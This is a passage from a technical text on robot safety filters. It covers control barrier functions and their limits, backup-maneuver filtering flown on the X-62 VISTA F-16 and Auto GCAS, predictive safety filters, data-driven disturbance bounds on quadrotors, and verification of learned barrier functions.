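The cruise control margin contains the speed, so the brakes act on it directly. Most safety rules for robots, however, involve only position. For the cart from the first section, the obvious barrier is its distance $p$ from the wall, which changes at the rate $-v$. The command doesn't appear in this rate, so the barrier condition is the same for every command. Braking affects the distance only by first changing the speed. Such a barrier has relative degree two, meaning that the command first appears in its second derivative.

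High-order CBFs deal with this by applying the condition twice. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, develop the general version. For the cart with constant gains, define

$$\psi = \dot h + \alpha_1 h = \alpha_1 p - v$$

and require $\dot\psi \ge -\alpha_2 \psi$. As long as $\psi$ stays positive, the cart obeys a speed limit of $\alpha_1 p$, which shrinks to zero at the wall. Written out, the condition on the command is

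$$u \le \alpha_1\alpha_2\, p - (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\, v.$$

Weak brakes can also make this condition impossible to meet. At the speed limit, $v = \alpha_1 p$, the condition requires braking of $\alpha_1 v$. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ per second and brakes of 2 m/s², the cart can always meet it at speeds up to 2 m/s. At 3 m/s and 3 m from the wall, the condition requires 3 m/s², so the QP has no solution, even though the cart needs only 2.25 m to stop. The barrier is therefore valid only if something else keeps the cart below 2 m/s.

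In Kim's simulations with ten round obstacles, the collision rate depended strongly on these gains. The robot could accelerate at up to 5 m/s², and both gains had the same value. With gains of 1 or 2, it had no collisions in 100 trials at any top speed from 1 to 5 m/s. With gains of 3, it had none at a top speed of 1 m/s but collided in 30 to 33% of trials at higher top speeds. With gains of 5, it collided in 50% of trials at 1 m/s, and the rate reached 82% at 3 m/s. All of these controllers enforced a "CBF condition", including those that collided. Kim also warns that 100 trials without a collision do not prove that a safe command exists in every state.

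In 2016, Ames and colleagues constructed barriers of higher relative degree, but only for unlimited commands, and called the case with limits an open question. Xiao and Belta eased the conflict between the barrier condition and command limits by adding penalty factors that make the $\alpha$ functions shallower. They tested this method on cruise control.

### Conflicts and false resting points

Each additional danger adds an inequality to the QP. Suppose the barrier for the car ahead requires braking of at least 1.11 m/s², while a barrier that protects against a tailgater permits at most 0.5 m/s². Each condition is easy to meet alone, but no command meets both. Li notes that a QP with several barriers has no general guarantee of a solution, and that badly chosen parameters make infeasibility more likely. Reachability avoids this problem by merging all the obstacles into a single failure set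 before computing the value function, which therefore accounts for conflicts between them. With barriers, someone has to prove that the conditions are compatible, and in 2016 Ames and colleagues still listed combining cruise control with lane keeping as future work.

A filtered robot can also be perfectly safe and never arrive. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show this with about the simplest robot there is: a point in the plane whose velocity follows the command directly. Its goal is at the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 has its center 3 units above the goal. The controller pulls the robot down the slope of

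$$V = \tfrac12\left(6x_1^2 + x_2^2\right),$$

which is zero at the goal, and a barrier keeps the robot out of the disk.

At the top of the disk, 4.5 units above the goal, the pull points straight down into the obstacle. The barrier cancels it, and the robot stops. Whether a small nudge to the side would free the robot depends on the shape of $V$. If the factor in front of $x_1^2$ were less than 3, the nudge would grow and the robot would slide around the disk. Here the factor is 6, so the controller corrects every sideways deviation and brings the robot back to the top. Even a robot that starts at (4, 4), well clear of the disk, is drawn to this point and fails to reach the goal.

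Reis and colleagues' remedy is to add a variable that rotates $V$ around the goal as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull and the barrier never line up exactly. For convex barriers and robots with enough independent actuators, they prove that no resting points remain on the edge of the obstacle. In simulation, all their trajectories reached the goal. For many robots, a simpler solution is a planner above the filter that picks a route around the obstacle. The barrier theorem itself guarantees only that the robot will stay out of the failure set.

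### Kim's critique

Kim's objection to theorems that assume a safe controller also applies to barrier functions. The theorem above holds only if $h$ is a control barrier function, so anyone who simply assumes this leaves out the necessary proof.

According to Kim, researchers often state their theory for general dynamics, use the distance to an obstacle as $h$ in a QP and declare the system safe, but then test it on a robot modeled without inertia. In Kim's own trials with such models, a disk and a three-joint arm, neither the CBF filter nor the naive check of the next step allowed any collisions.

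The objection is weaker for slow robot arms, because a fast inner controller tracks the commanded joint speeds closely and a model without inertia can therefore describe the arm fairly well. But much of the safety then comes from the inner controller and the low speed, so the experiment is poor evidence that the method would keep a drone or a running humanoid safe. Moving obstacles make the problem harder for any robot, as Kim acknowledges, because $h$ can fall even while the robot stands still.

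The cruise control papers meet Kim's standard better than many of the papers that cite them. They state the braking limit, show that the first barrier could not stay within it, and present another that could.

### Ways to supply the missing proof

For small systems, reachability provides a barrier directly. For example, the repaired function $h_F$ is the lowest value that $D - 1.8v$ will reach if the car brakes as well as it can, which makes it the safety value function for that margin. Ames and colleagues note that it gives the largest safe set when drag is ignored. For other systems, an engineer can compute the value function on a grid and use it as $h$ in the QP, which combines the largest safe set with gentle intervention. Li still calls the result a candidate, because the theorem requires a smooth $h$ and value functions can have kinks, like the ridge in the aircraft game.

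Input-constrained CBFs start from a candidate CBF and trim its set in stages until the available commands can keep the system inside the remaining set from any point in it. Agrawal and Panagou (2021) introduced them in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* and tested them on cruise control and a spacecraft rendezvous. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes a cruise control simulation with braking limited to 0.25 g. The standard QP reached that limit after 5.9 seconds, and the car left the safe set. The input-constrained version began to brake at 2.9 seconds and kept the car inside. The method still requires someone to choose several $\alpha$ functions, which were chosen "(arbitrarily)" in this example, and to check that the trimming has worked.

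*Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) generalizes the cruise control repair differently, by predicting how far $h$ will fall under a fixed controller before it stops falling. Backup-set CBFs, covered in the next section, use a similar prediction. Neural CBFs learn $h$ from data.

Even when the QP always has a solution, a safety filter can protect one quantity while the rest of the state grows without bound. A self-balancing scooter, for example, could obey a barrier on its distance from a wall and still fall over, because the barrier does not constrain its tilt. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) derive "minimum phase" conditions under which the whole state stays bounded. Roughly, it must be possible to steady the part of the state that the barrier leaves out using only commands that the barrier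 permits. Their definition of a CBF places no limits on the commands, however, so these conditions do not replace a check of the actuator limits.

### Barriers and reachability on the same vehicle

Li ran both methods on a simulated car that moves like one of the aircraft in the previous section, at a constant speed of 1 with steering as its only control. The car started at (−5, 3) and had to reach a small disk around (4, 2) without entering an obstacle of radius 2 centered at (0, 2). Both controllers succeeded. The test was easy, with one starting point, no disturbance, and a car that could turn in a circle of radius one third, so it provides little evidence about which method is safer.

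According to Li, a reachability computation takes seconds to hours and is usually done before the robot starts, while a barrier QP takes milliseconds and is solved as the robot runs. But the basic CBF condition ignores disturbances, so it needs a robust variant where they matter. There is also no general method for finding a suitable $h$ and $\alpha$ for a new robot with inertia and weak motors.

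## An F-16 whose pilot tried to break its limits: backup maneuvers and prediction

When engineers cannot find a barrier function, they can often still specify a maneuver that ends somewhere safe. A computer can simulate this backup maneuver from the robot's current state, and the smallest safety margin along the simulated path serves as the barrier function. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used this method on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. During five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California between September 9 and 20, 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to force the jet through limits on altitude, position and g-force. The team's filter, Guardrails, completed all 14 test points. As far as the team knows, these were the first flights of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

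### A barrier from a simulated maneuver

The backup maneuver on VISTA is a level 180-degree turn, in whichever direction is shorter, that takes the jet away from a boundary ahead. The maneuver must end in a backup set, a small set of states that are known to be safe and in which the fallback policy can keep the aircraft forever. Here that set contains the states in which the jet has completed the turn.

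Let $l(x)$ be the margin at this moment, for example the height above an altitude floor, and let $x_b(s)$ be the predicted state $s$ seconds into the maneuver. The barrier is

$$h(x) = \min\Big\{ \min_{0 \le s \le T} l\big(x_b(s)\big),\;\; l_b\big(x_b(T)\big) \Big\},$$

where $T$ is the length of the simulation and $l_b$ is positive inside the backup set. If $h$ is zero or more, the maneuver breaks no limit and ends in the backup set. Engineers call $h$ an implicit barrier because nobody writes down a formula for it. The states with $h \ge 0$ form a safe set, since an aircraft that has flown part of a safe maneuver can always fly the rest.

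For the cart, with full braking as the maneuver and standstill as the backup set, this recipe gives back $p - v^2/(2a)$, and so the largest safe set. An aircraft usually gets a smaller one. In a level turn at speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, the radius and the load factor are

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}, \qquad N = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}.$$

The load factor is the g-force that the pilot feels. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, it is 2 g and the turn radius is 2.35 km. If the jet is flying straight at a boundary 5 km ahead, the turn keeps it at least 2.65 km away (ignoring the time it takes to roll into the bank). If the boundary is 2 km ahead, $h$ is −0.35 km and the filter classifies the state as unsafe. But a negative $h$ means only that this maneuver fails. A turn at 75 degrees has a radius of 1.09 km and would clear the same boundary, at 3.9 g.

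The method's advantage is that it needs only one simulation per check. A reachability grid for VISTA's model, which has eight state variables, would need about $10^{16}$ points.

### Sharing the controls

An implicit barrier can go into a quadratic program like any other barrier. The program then needs the slope of $h$, though, and so has to work out how every point of the simulated maneuver would shift if the current state were slightly different. Singletary and colleagues avoided this by mixing the pilot's command with that of the backup maneuver:

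$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot flies the jet. At $h = 0$, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup maneuver has full control. The constant $\beta$ sets how late the handover happens.

Suppose the jet is descending toward a floor, the pilot asks for 0.5 g to push the nose down further, and the backup maneuver asks for 1.5 g to level off. With $\beta = 0.005$ per foot (the numbers are only for illustration), the blend works out as follows:

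| Margin $h$ | Share of the backup, $\lambda$ | Load factor sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 0.007 | 0.51 g |
| 300 ft | 0.22 | 0.72 g |
| 100 ft | 0.61 | 1.11 g |
| 0 ft | 1 | 1.5 g |

At a margin of about 140 feet the command passes 1 g, and the nose stops dropping even though the pilot is still pushing.

To leave the safe set, the jet would have to pass through a state with $h = 0$, where it flies the backup maneuver, which stays inside the set. The cruise controller's quadratic program could run out of permitted commands, but this rule cannot, because a mixture of two commands within the actuator limits is also within them. Several limits can be combined by setting $l$ to the smallest of their margins. This creates kinks, but they do no harm because the rule never uses a slope.

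Unlike a quadratic program, the blending rule doesn't check whether the pilot's command is dangerous, so at a margin of 100 feet it mixes in 61% of the backup command even if the pilot is already pulling up. The pilot regains full control only as the simulated margin grows.

### What happened in the air

For the altitude test, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, and the jet started just below 21,000 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the jet stayed within both limits throughout. The pilot always kept some control because $\lambda$ never reached 1, and $\lambda$ fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit. While the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the jet bobbed gently up and down for about 50 seconds as control shifted back and forth. A more forceful blending rule would have reduced the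 bobbing, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more control.

The next limit was a geofence, a virtual wall that closes off part of the airspace. The jet flew straight at it, and after about 25 seconds Guardrails began to bank the jet, turning it parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried to roll hard toward the fence for another 25 seconds, but with $\lambda$ near 1, the jet barely responded.

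The final tests combined the fence and the floor with a load-factor limit. In one, Guardrails held the jet along the fence at a bank of 75 degrees. The pilot flew away, then turned back with the nose down and reached the fence and the floor at almost the same time. When the pilot then pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails let the jet climb but capped the command at 4 g. In another test, which lasted 10 minutes, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits.

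The measured load factor went outside its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced the limits by clamping the commanded load factor to the allowed range, which was 0.2 to 4 g in the first test. This would be enough if the jet followed commands with a simple lag that never overshoots, as the model assumes, but the real response is more complicated. A narrower range for the command would probably have fixed the problem. Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, which counts the flights with these overshoots as successes.

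### What the proof leaves out

The proof applies to the model, whose eight state variables are roll, pitch, heading, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor. In the model, the jet is a point that moves exactly in the direction of its nose, in still air. In the example above, a 20 m/s wind toward the boundary would carry the jet roughly 370 m farther during the 18 seconds it needs to turn 90 degrees. The model also has no equation for airspeed, and in some of the tests the jet lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

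They also cite earlier work in which filters based on much simpler models kept drones and four-legged robots safe. Those results are encouraging, but they depend on how closely the real machine follows the simple model, and the overshoots show that VISTA followed its model imperfectly.

*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) accounts for disturbances such as wind by simulating the backup policy under a range of them and building the barrier from the worst result. On a real quadcopter, treating model errors as disturbances worked better than ignoring them. However, the method estimates the worst case from samples, so it could miss a worse one. It also replaces the backup set with a simulation, and someone has to verify that the simulation is long enough to include the most dangerous moment for the chosen policy.

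Engineers designed the backup maneuver, tuning the turn in simulation and asking pilots how it felt. Guardrails started to intervene relatively far from the floor, and a better maneuver or blending rule would give the pilot more room.

### The filter that already saves pilots

A simpler filter of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has flown on F-16s since 2014. Aviation engineers call safety filtering run time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

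The system predicts the path of its single recovery maneuver, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system takes over completely, rather than blending control as Guardrails does, and holds the maneuver until the jet is clear.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". This order makes sense because a pilot can turn Auto GCAS off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would already have reacted. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that the system would not be a nuisance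 if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up.

Before the system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, which refers to 2020 as a future date, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. It also states that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

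This is much stronger evidence for backup maneuvers than 14 test points. But Auto GCAS handles a rare emergency, and an abrupt switch hardly matters when the pilot is unconscious. A learned task policy that routinely works near its limits would trigger a switching filter often, so it would benefit more from the smoother handover of Guardrails.

### When the backup test is too strict

Judging safety by the backup maneuver can also stop a robot from doing its job. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot that had to get through a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s. The robot's top speed was 1.5 m/s, so it could not outrun the obstacle. Its backup maneuver was to drive into a recess in the wall and wait.

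They compared three filters. A backup CBF uses the implicit barrier in a quadratic program. Model predictive shielding simulates the task policy for one control interval, here 0.05 seconds, followed by the backup maneuver. If that path is unsafe, it switches to the backup. With either filter, the robot kept returning to the recess whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. The third filter, gatekeeper, tries many switching times and lets the task policy continue if at least one of them is safe. It computed a path on which the robot could leave the recess after the obstacle had passed and reach the goal region before the next pass.

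With gatekeeper, the task policy stayed in control 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for model predictive shielding and 28.8% for the backup CBF, averaged over only five trials. Gatekeeper achieved this by looking up to 10 seconds ahead before a 12-second backup maneuver, which required knowing the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds in advance. Predicting that far ahead is hard in a corridor full of people, though easy in a simulation.

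### Planning a new escape at every step

A predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced, has no fixed maneuver. It looks for a new escape plan at every step, using the methods of model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly plans a short sequence of commands and carries out only the first. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, describe the optimization problem. Without the extra terms that handle disturbances, it is

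$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \;\lVert u_0 - u_{\text{task}} \rVert$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x, \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad u_i \in U, \quad x_i \notin F, \quad x_N \in S_b,$$

for $i = 0, \dots, N-1$, where $x$ is the current state, $U$ the set of available commands, $F$ the failure set and $S_b$ a backup set outside it. The filter searches for a plan of $N$ commands that avoids the failure set and ends in the backup set. Among all such plans, it picks one whose first command is as close as possible to what the task policy wants.

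One successful plan guarantees that another will exist at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. Suppose the filter has found the commands $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and sends $u_0$, and the robot arrives at the predicted state $x_1$. The remaining commands $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ still lead safely to $x_N$ in the backup set. Adding one command from the fallback policy keeps the robot in that set and completes a new plan of $N$ commands. The optimizer may find a better plan, but this one is always available.

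The argument depends on the backup set. Without it, a cart could have a plan that avoids the wall for the next second and still be moving too fast to stop in time. The plan must also be long enough to reach the backup set. If the backup set is standstill and the plan lasts one second, a cart that brakes at 2 m/s² has no valid plan at any speed above 2 m/s, even in an empty hall.

Because the optimizer chooses every command, the filter can find escapes that a fixed maneuver misses, such as the 75-degree turn in the earlier example, but it needs more computation. The problem is also often non-convex, so a solver can return a poor plan or fail to find one even when one exists. Knoedler and colleagues note that solving time typically grows with the cube of the plan's length, while the quadratic program for an implicit barrier takes the same time to solve regardless of the simulated maneuver's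 length.

The feasibility argument also holds only if the robot arrives at $x_1$. If a gust pushes it elsewhere, the old plan may no longer work, and the solver may find no new one. Engineers often let the plan violate the limits slightly, at a penalty, but this usually gives up the guarantee once a violation occurs. Didier and Zeilinger describe a version that restores some of the guarantee. It first solves an optimization problem to find the smallest violation needed, then solves a second to choose the command. With an accurate model, this brings the robot back to the safe set, but it doubles the number of problems to solve. They therefore train an approximation of the resulting barrier in advance, so that the filter needs to look only one step ahead. They test it on simulated miniature race cars.

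### A policy with several options

Keeping close to a single command can leave a robot stuck. If the task policy wants to drive to a parking space behind a wall, the nearest safe behavior may be to stop at the wall forever. Many learned policies offer several options with different probabilities, though. In November 2026, Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, presented a filter that considers all of them at once. It replaces the distance to one command with

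$$-\log \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}\big(x_{0:N};\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m\big),$$

where $x_{0:N}$ is the planned path and $\alpha_m$ the weight of option $m$. Each option is a bell-shaped distribution $\mathcal{N}$ of paths around a typical path $\mu_m$, with spread $\Sigma_m$. The result is low for a path close to any likely option, so when a wall blocks the favorite, the optimizer can move to another one without a separate rule for switching.

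The tests simulated parking with four possible spaces. In 50 scenarios, a wall blocked the preferred side. The older filter, which followed only the most likely option, never reached a space in these scenarios, while the new one always did when it planned two seconds ahead. In 50 scenarios without the wall, the older filter succeeded every time and the new one 49 times. Neither had a collision. The new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step, just within the 100 milliseconds between commands.

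The collision result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The filter has no backup set, and Jun and Joa state that it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. In their simulation, the car's speed matches the command at the next time step, so the car can stop from its top speed of 3 m/s in a tenth of a second. It can therefore escape from almost any state, and the missing backup set hardly matters, but a heavier vehicle would need one.

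### Robots that cannot simply stop

All of these filters depend on a safe state the machine can reach. Hobbs and colleagues give natural choices for several machines. A car can stop, and a drone that takes off vertically can hover or land. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air but can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. Before the VISTA flights, a version of Guardrails stopped a quadrotor from over 100 km/h in front of a virtual wall.

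Even for these machines, the choice depends on the surroundings. In the hallway simulation, standing still was safe only in the recess or at the goal, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash.

Backup maneuvers are harder to design for walking robots, because a robot in mid-stride may have its weight outside its supporting foot and will fall if its joints freeze. It may need one or two more steps to reach a stable stance, and whether it can take them depends on the ground, its speed, its posture and what it is carrying. Standing still can serve as a backup set, but no short formula describes how to get there, as one does for braking or turning. The fallback policy has to be a balance controller. For recent humanoids that is often a neural network, which engineers can simulate but can't easily prove will behave as intended.

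## A quadrotor that learns its own dynamics: safety from data

Every filter described so far relies on a model of the machine, and a loose bound on the model's error leaves only a small safe set. Wabersich and colleagues also count building and checking an accurate model among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller.

A robot can instead measure the error in its own model while it works. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues tested this in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). Their small quadrotors learned to follow a target altitude indoors while a reachability filter kept them off the floor and ceiling.

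### Turning flight data into a bound

The quadrotor's state has two numbers, its altitude $x_1$ and its vertical speed $x_2$. The dynamics are

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = k_T u + k_0 - 9.8 + d(x),$$

where $u$ is the thrust command, between 0 and 1. The team found the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ by putting the vehicle on a scale and reading off how much lighter it became as the thrust rose. The disturbance $d(x)$ stands for every force the model leaves out. The failure set contains all altitudes below 0 or above 2.8 m.

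Suppose the model predicts an acceleration of −0.4 m/s² and the vehicle measures −1.0 m/s². The disturbance at that state was then −0.6 m/s², give or take some sensor noise. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, extends such measurements to states the vehicle hasn't visited. Its main ingredient is a kernel, a formula for how similar the disturbance should be at two states:

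$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_i \frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the typical size of the disturbance, and $\ell_i$ is the distance in altitude or speed over which it changes noticeably. After measurements $\hat d$ at a set of states $X$, the estimate at a new state and its variance are

$$\bar d(x) = k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma_n^2 I]^{-1}\hat d, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma_n^2 I]^{-1}k(X,x),$$

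where $K$ holds the kernel values between the measured states and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The bound is $\bar d(x) \pm 1.96\,\sigma(x)$, which contains the disturbance with a probability of 95% if the assumptions hold. With the single measurement of −0.6, $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\sigma_n = 0.2$ (illustrative values), it works out as follows:

| Distance from the measured state | Estimate (m/s²) | 95% bound (m/s²) |
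|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | −0.96 to −0.19 |
| one length $\ell$ | −0.35 | −1.93 to 1.23 |
| three lengths $\ell$ | −0.01 | −1.97 to 1.95 |

The bound on the disturbance is tight where the vehicle has flown and wide elsewhere. The reachability computation then assumes the worst disturbance within the bound at each state.

A tighter bound on the disturbance enlarges the safe set. Suppose a quadrotor is falling at 2 m/s and its full thrust would slow it at 5 m/s² without any disturbance. If the disturbance can pull it down at up to 1.5 m/s², the quadrotor needs up to 0.57 m to stop. If the data show that the pull is at most 0.5 m/s², it needs at most 0.44 m, so the filter can let it fly lower.

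### Measurements that contradict the model

Recomputing the safe set took about two seconds in flight, and for larger systems it can take minutes. In the meantime the filter watches whether new measurements still fit the bound it is using. At the current state it computes

$$\lambda(x) = P\big(d(x) \text{ lies within the bound} \mid \text{all measurements so far}\big)$$

and leaves the task policy in control only while $V(x) > 0$ and $\lambda(x)$ is above a threshold. Otherwise it sends the fallback command.

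Right after a computation, $\lambda$ is 95% everywhere. Suppose the bound at some state is ±0.98 m/s², based on a disturbance estimate of zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If new measurements shift the estimate to −0.8 m/s², the probability that the disturbance lies within the old bound drops to 64%. With a threshold of 80%, the fallback then takes over and moves the vehicle toward states with a higher safety value, even though the safety value function is still positive.

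Moving early helps because each contour of $V$ above zero encloses a safe set, even with disturbances, so the bound only has to hold along one contour between the vehicle and the edge. Ideally, the filter would compute the probability that at least one such contour exists. But the numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25 points at once, so the flights used the check at the current state instead. That check does not establish long-run safety, and Fisac and colleagues call it a useful heuristic.

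### What happened in flight

One flight began in mid-air with every weight of the learning controller at zero. The quadrotor fell freely until it reached the edge of the safe set, where the filter applied full thrust and held it just above the floor. The filter and the learning controller then alternated rapidly for a while. After about 40 seconds the learning controller got the quadrotor to climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a target that jumped between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The filter used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s². Its interventions slowed the learning, because the algorithm could learn only from the effects of its own commands.

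In another flight, the quadrotor updated its disturbance bound and computed a new safe set from the first 10 seconds of data, but this set was too large. The measured disturbance kept approaching the edge of the new bound, so the confidence check intervened several times and kept the vehicle away from the floor. A third safe set, computed from 20 seconds of data, was larger than the cautious original but smaller than the second, and the check did not intervene again.

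The last test used a fan on the floor, aimed at a lighter quadrotor and switched on after about 45 seconds. The filter's bound was fixed at ±2 m/s². Without the confidence check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

These few flights, with two state variables, are good evidence that the check is worth having. The flight with the overly large set is the most instructive, because the "95%" bound was unreliable and a heuristic prevented the harm.

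### What the probability rests on

The 95% applies to each state separately. A vehicle passes through many states, and the chance that the bound holds at all of them is lower.

The figure also depends on the assumption that the disturbance behaves like a random draw from the chosen Gaussian process, with independent Gaussian noise. The quadrotor estimated $\sigma_f$, $\sigma_n$ and the lengths $\ell_i$ from its own flight data, so a short, uneventful flight can make the disturbance look smoother than it is.

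One can treat the disturbance as a fixed unknown function instead of a random draw. A valid bound then has the form $\bar d(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma(x)$, but the factor $\beta$ depends on an upper limit for the function's RKHS norm, which grows as the function becomes rougher relative to the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot derive this limit from what they usually know about a machine. They examined algorithms that tune controllers while trying only safe settings. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations of the most popular type set $\beta$ to 2 or some other constant, so the guarantee no longer holds. In their simulations, both this shortcut and a wrong limit on the norm led to safety violations.

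The problem is still largely unsolved, according to the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025). *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) proposes estimating the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as samples are added. Noise also needs care. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bounds in a simulated control task, where the controller's success rate depended on which bound it used.

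Fiedler and colleagues suggest a simpler assumption, a limit $L$ on how fast the function can change, together with a limit $E$ on the noise. If a sensor reads $-0.6$ m/s², $E$ is 0.2 m/s² and $L$ is 1 m/s² per meter, then the disturbance half a meter away lies between $-1.3$ and $0.1$ m/s². Engineers can often get $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation, and they can debate whether it is right. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe if the unknown dynamics could be anything, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

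### Learning the barrier function itself

Data can also supply the safety function. A neural CBF is a neural network $h_\theta(x)$ that engineers train to behave like a control barrier function. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* by Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), training starts with random states, and the network learns to output positive values outside the failure set and negative values inside it. A further penalty then comes in for violations of the barrier condition, essentially the average over the sampled states of

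$$\max\Big(0,\; -\big[\max_{u}\nabla h_\theta(x)\cdot f(x,u) + \alpha\, h_\theta(x)\big]\Big).$$

If the network's value at a state is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1, and the value falls at a rate of 0.8 even under the best available command, then the bracket is −0.3 and the penalty is 0.3. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce this penalty.

These goals conflict. The cart 2 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s is outside the failure set, so the first part of the training pushes the value there to be positive, even though a crash is certain. The designer's choice of penalty weights determines which goal takes priority, and Vertovec and colleagues call the procedure "somewhat heuristic".

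A low training loss doesn't prove much either. Suppose the condition fails in a region that makes up one millionth of the state space. A sample of 100,000 random states has about a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the loss can be exactly zero. The region may still matter a lot if it lies at the edge of the safe set, because a filtered robot with an aggressive task policy spends much of its time near that edge.

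### Proving that the network is right

Formal verification checks the condition at every state in a region, including those that were not sampled. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. On each simplex, they compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network's value, its slopes and the dynamics, and combine them into bounds on the barrier condition. If the lower bound satisfies the condition, the condition holds on the whole simplex. If the upper bound violates it at a state where $h_\theta$ is positive, that state is a counterexample, which engineers can add to the training data. If neither happens, the algorithm splits the simplex in two at its longest edge and repeats the check on each half.

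Their program verified a network with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, whereas an older type of solver needed more than ten minutes. The hardest case took 36 minutes and involved about three million regions. The benchmarks were small, including several systems with only two state variables and a pole-balancing cart with four. For networks built from the common ReLU units, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, so it too can confirm or refute a barrier.

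### Testing on random states

For larger systems, engineers can fall back on statistics. Suppose more than 0.1% of states violate the condition. A randomly drawn state then passes the test with a probability below 0.999, and $N$ independent ones all pass with a probability below $0.999^N$. To push this below one in a million requires

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 10^{-6}}{\ln 0.999} \approx 13{,}808.6.$$

If 13,809 independently sampled states all satisfy the condition, then with confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$, at most 0.1% of states drawn the same way violate it. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which is why the method works where grids and formal proofs fail.

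Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use a version that tolerates some failures. Suppose $k$ of the $N$ samples fail. The violating share is then at most $q$ with confidence $1-\beta$, if a share of exactly $q$ would produce so few failures with a probability of no more than $\beta$:

$$(1-q)^N + N q\,(1-q)^{N-1} + \dots + \binom{N}{k} q^k (1-q)^{N-k} \le \beta.$$

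With one failure, supporting the same claim about 0.1% takes about 16,700 samples. The formula comes from scenario optimization, which draws conclusions about all cases from a random sample of them. Split conformal prediction is a related method that ranks the errors on test samples and uses one of the largest as the limit for future errors. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction reduces to the scenario method.

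They applied their test to a value function from DeepReach for three simulated vehicles that had to avoid one another, a system with nine state variables. Accepting a few failures lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but enlarged the certified set by about 45%.

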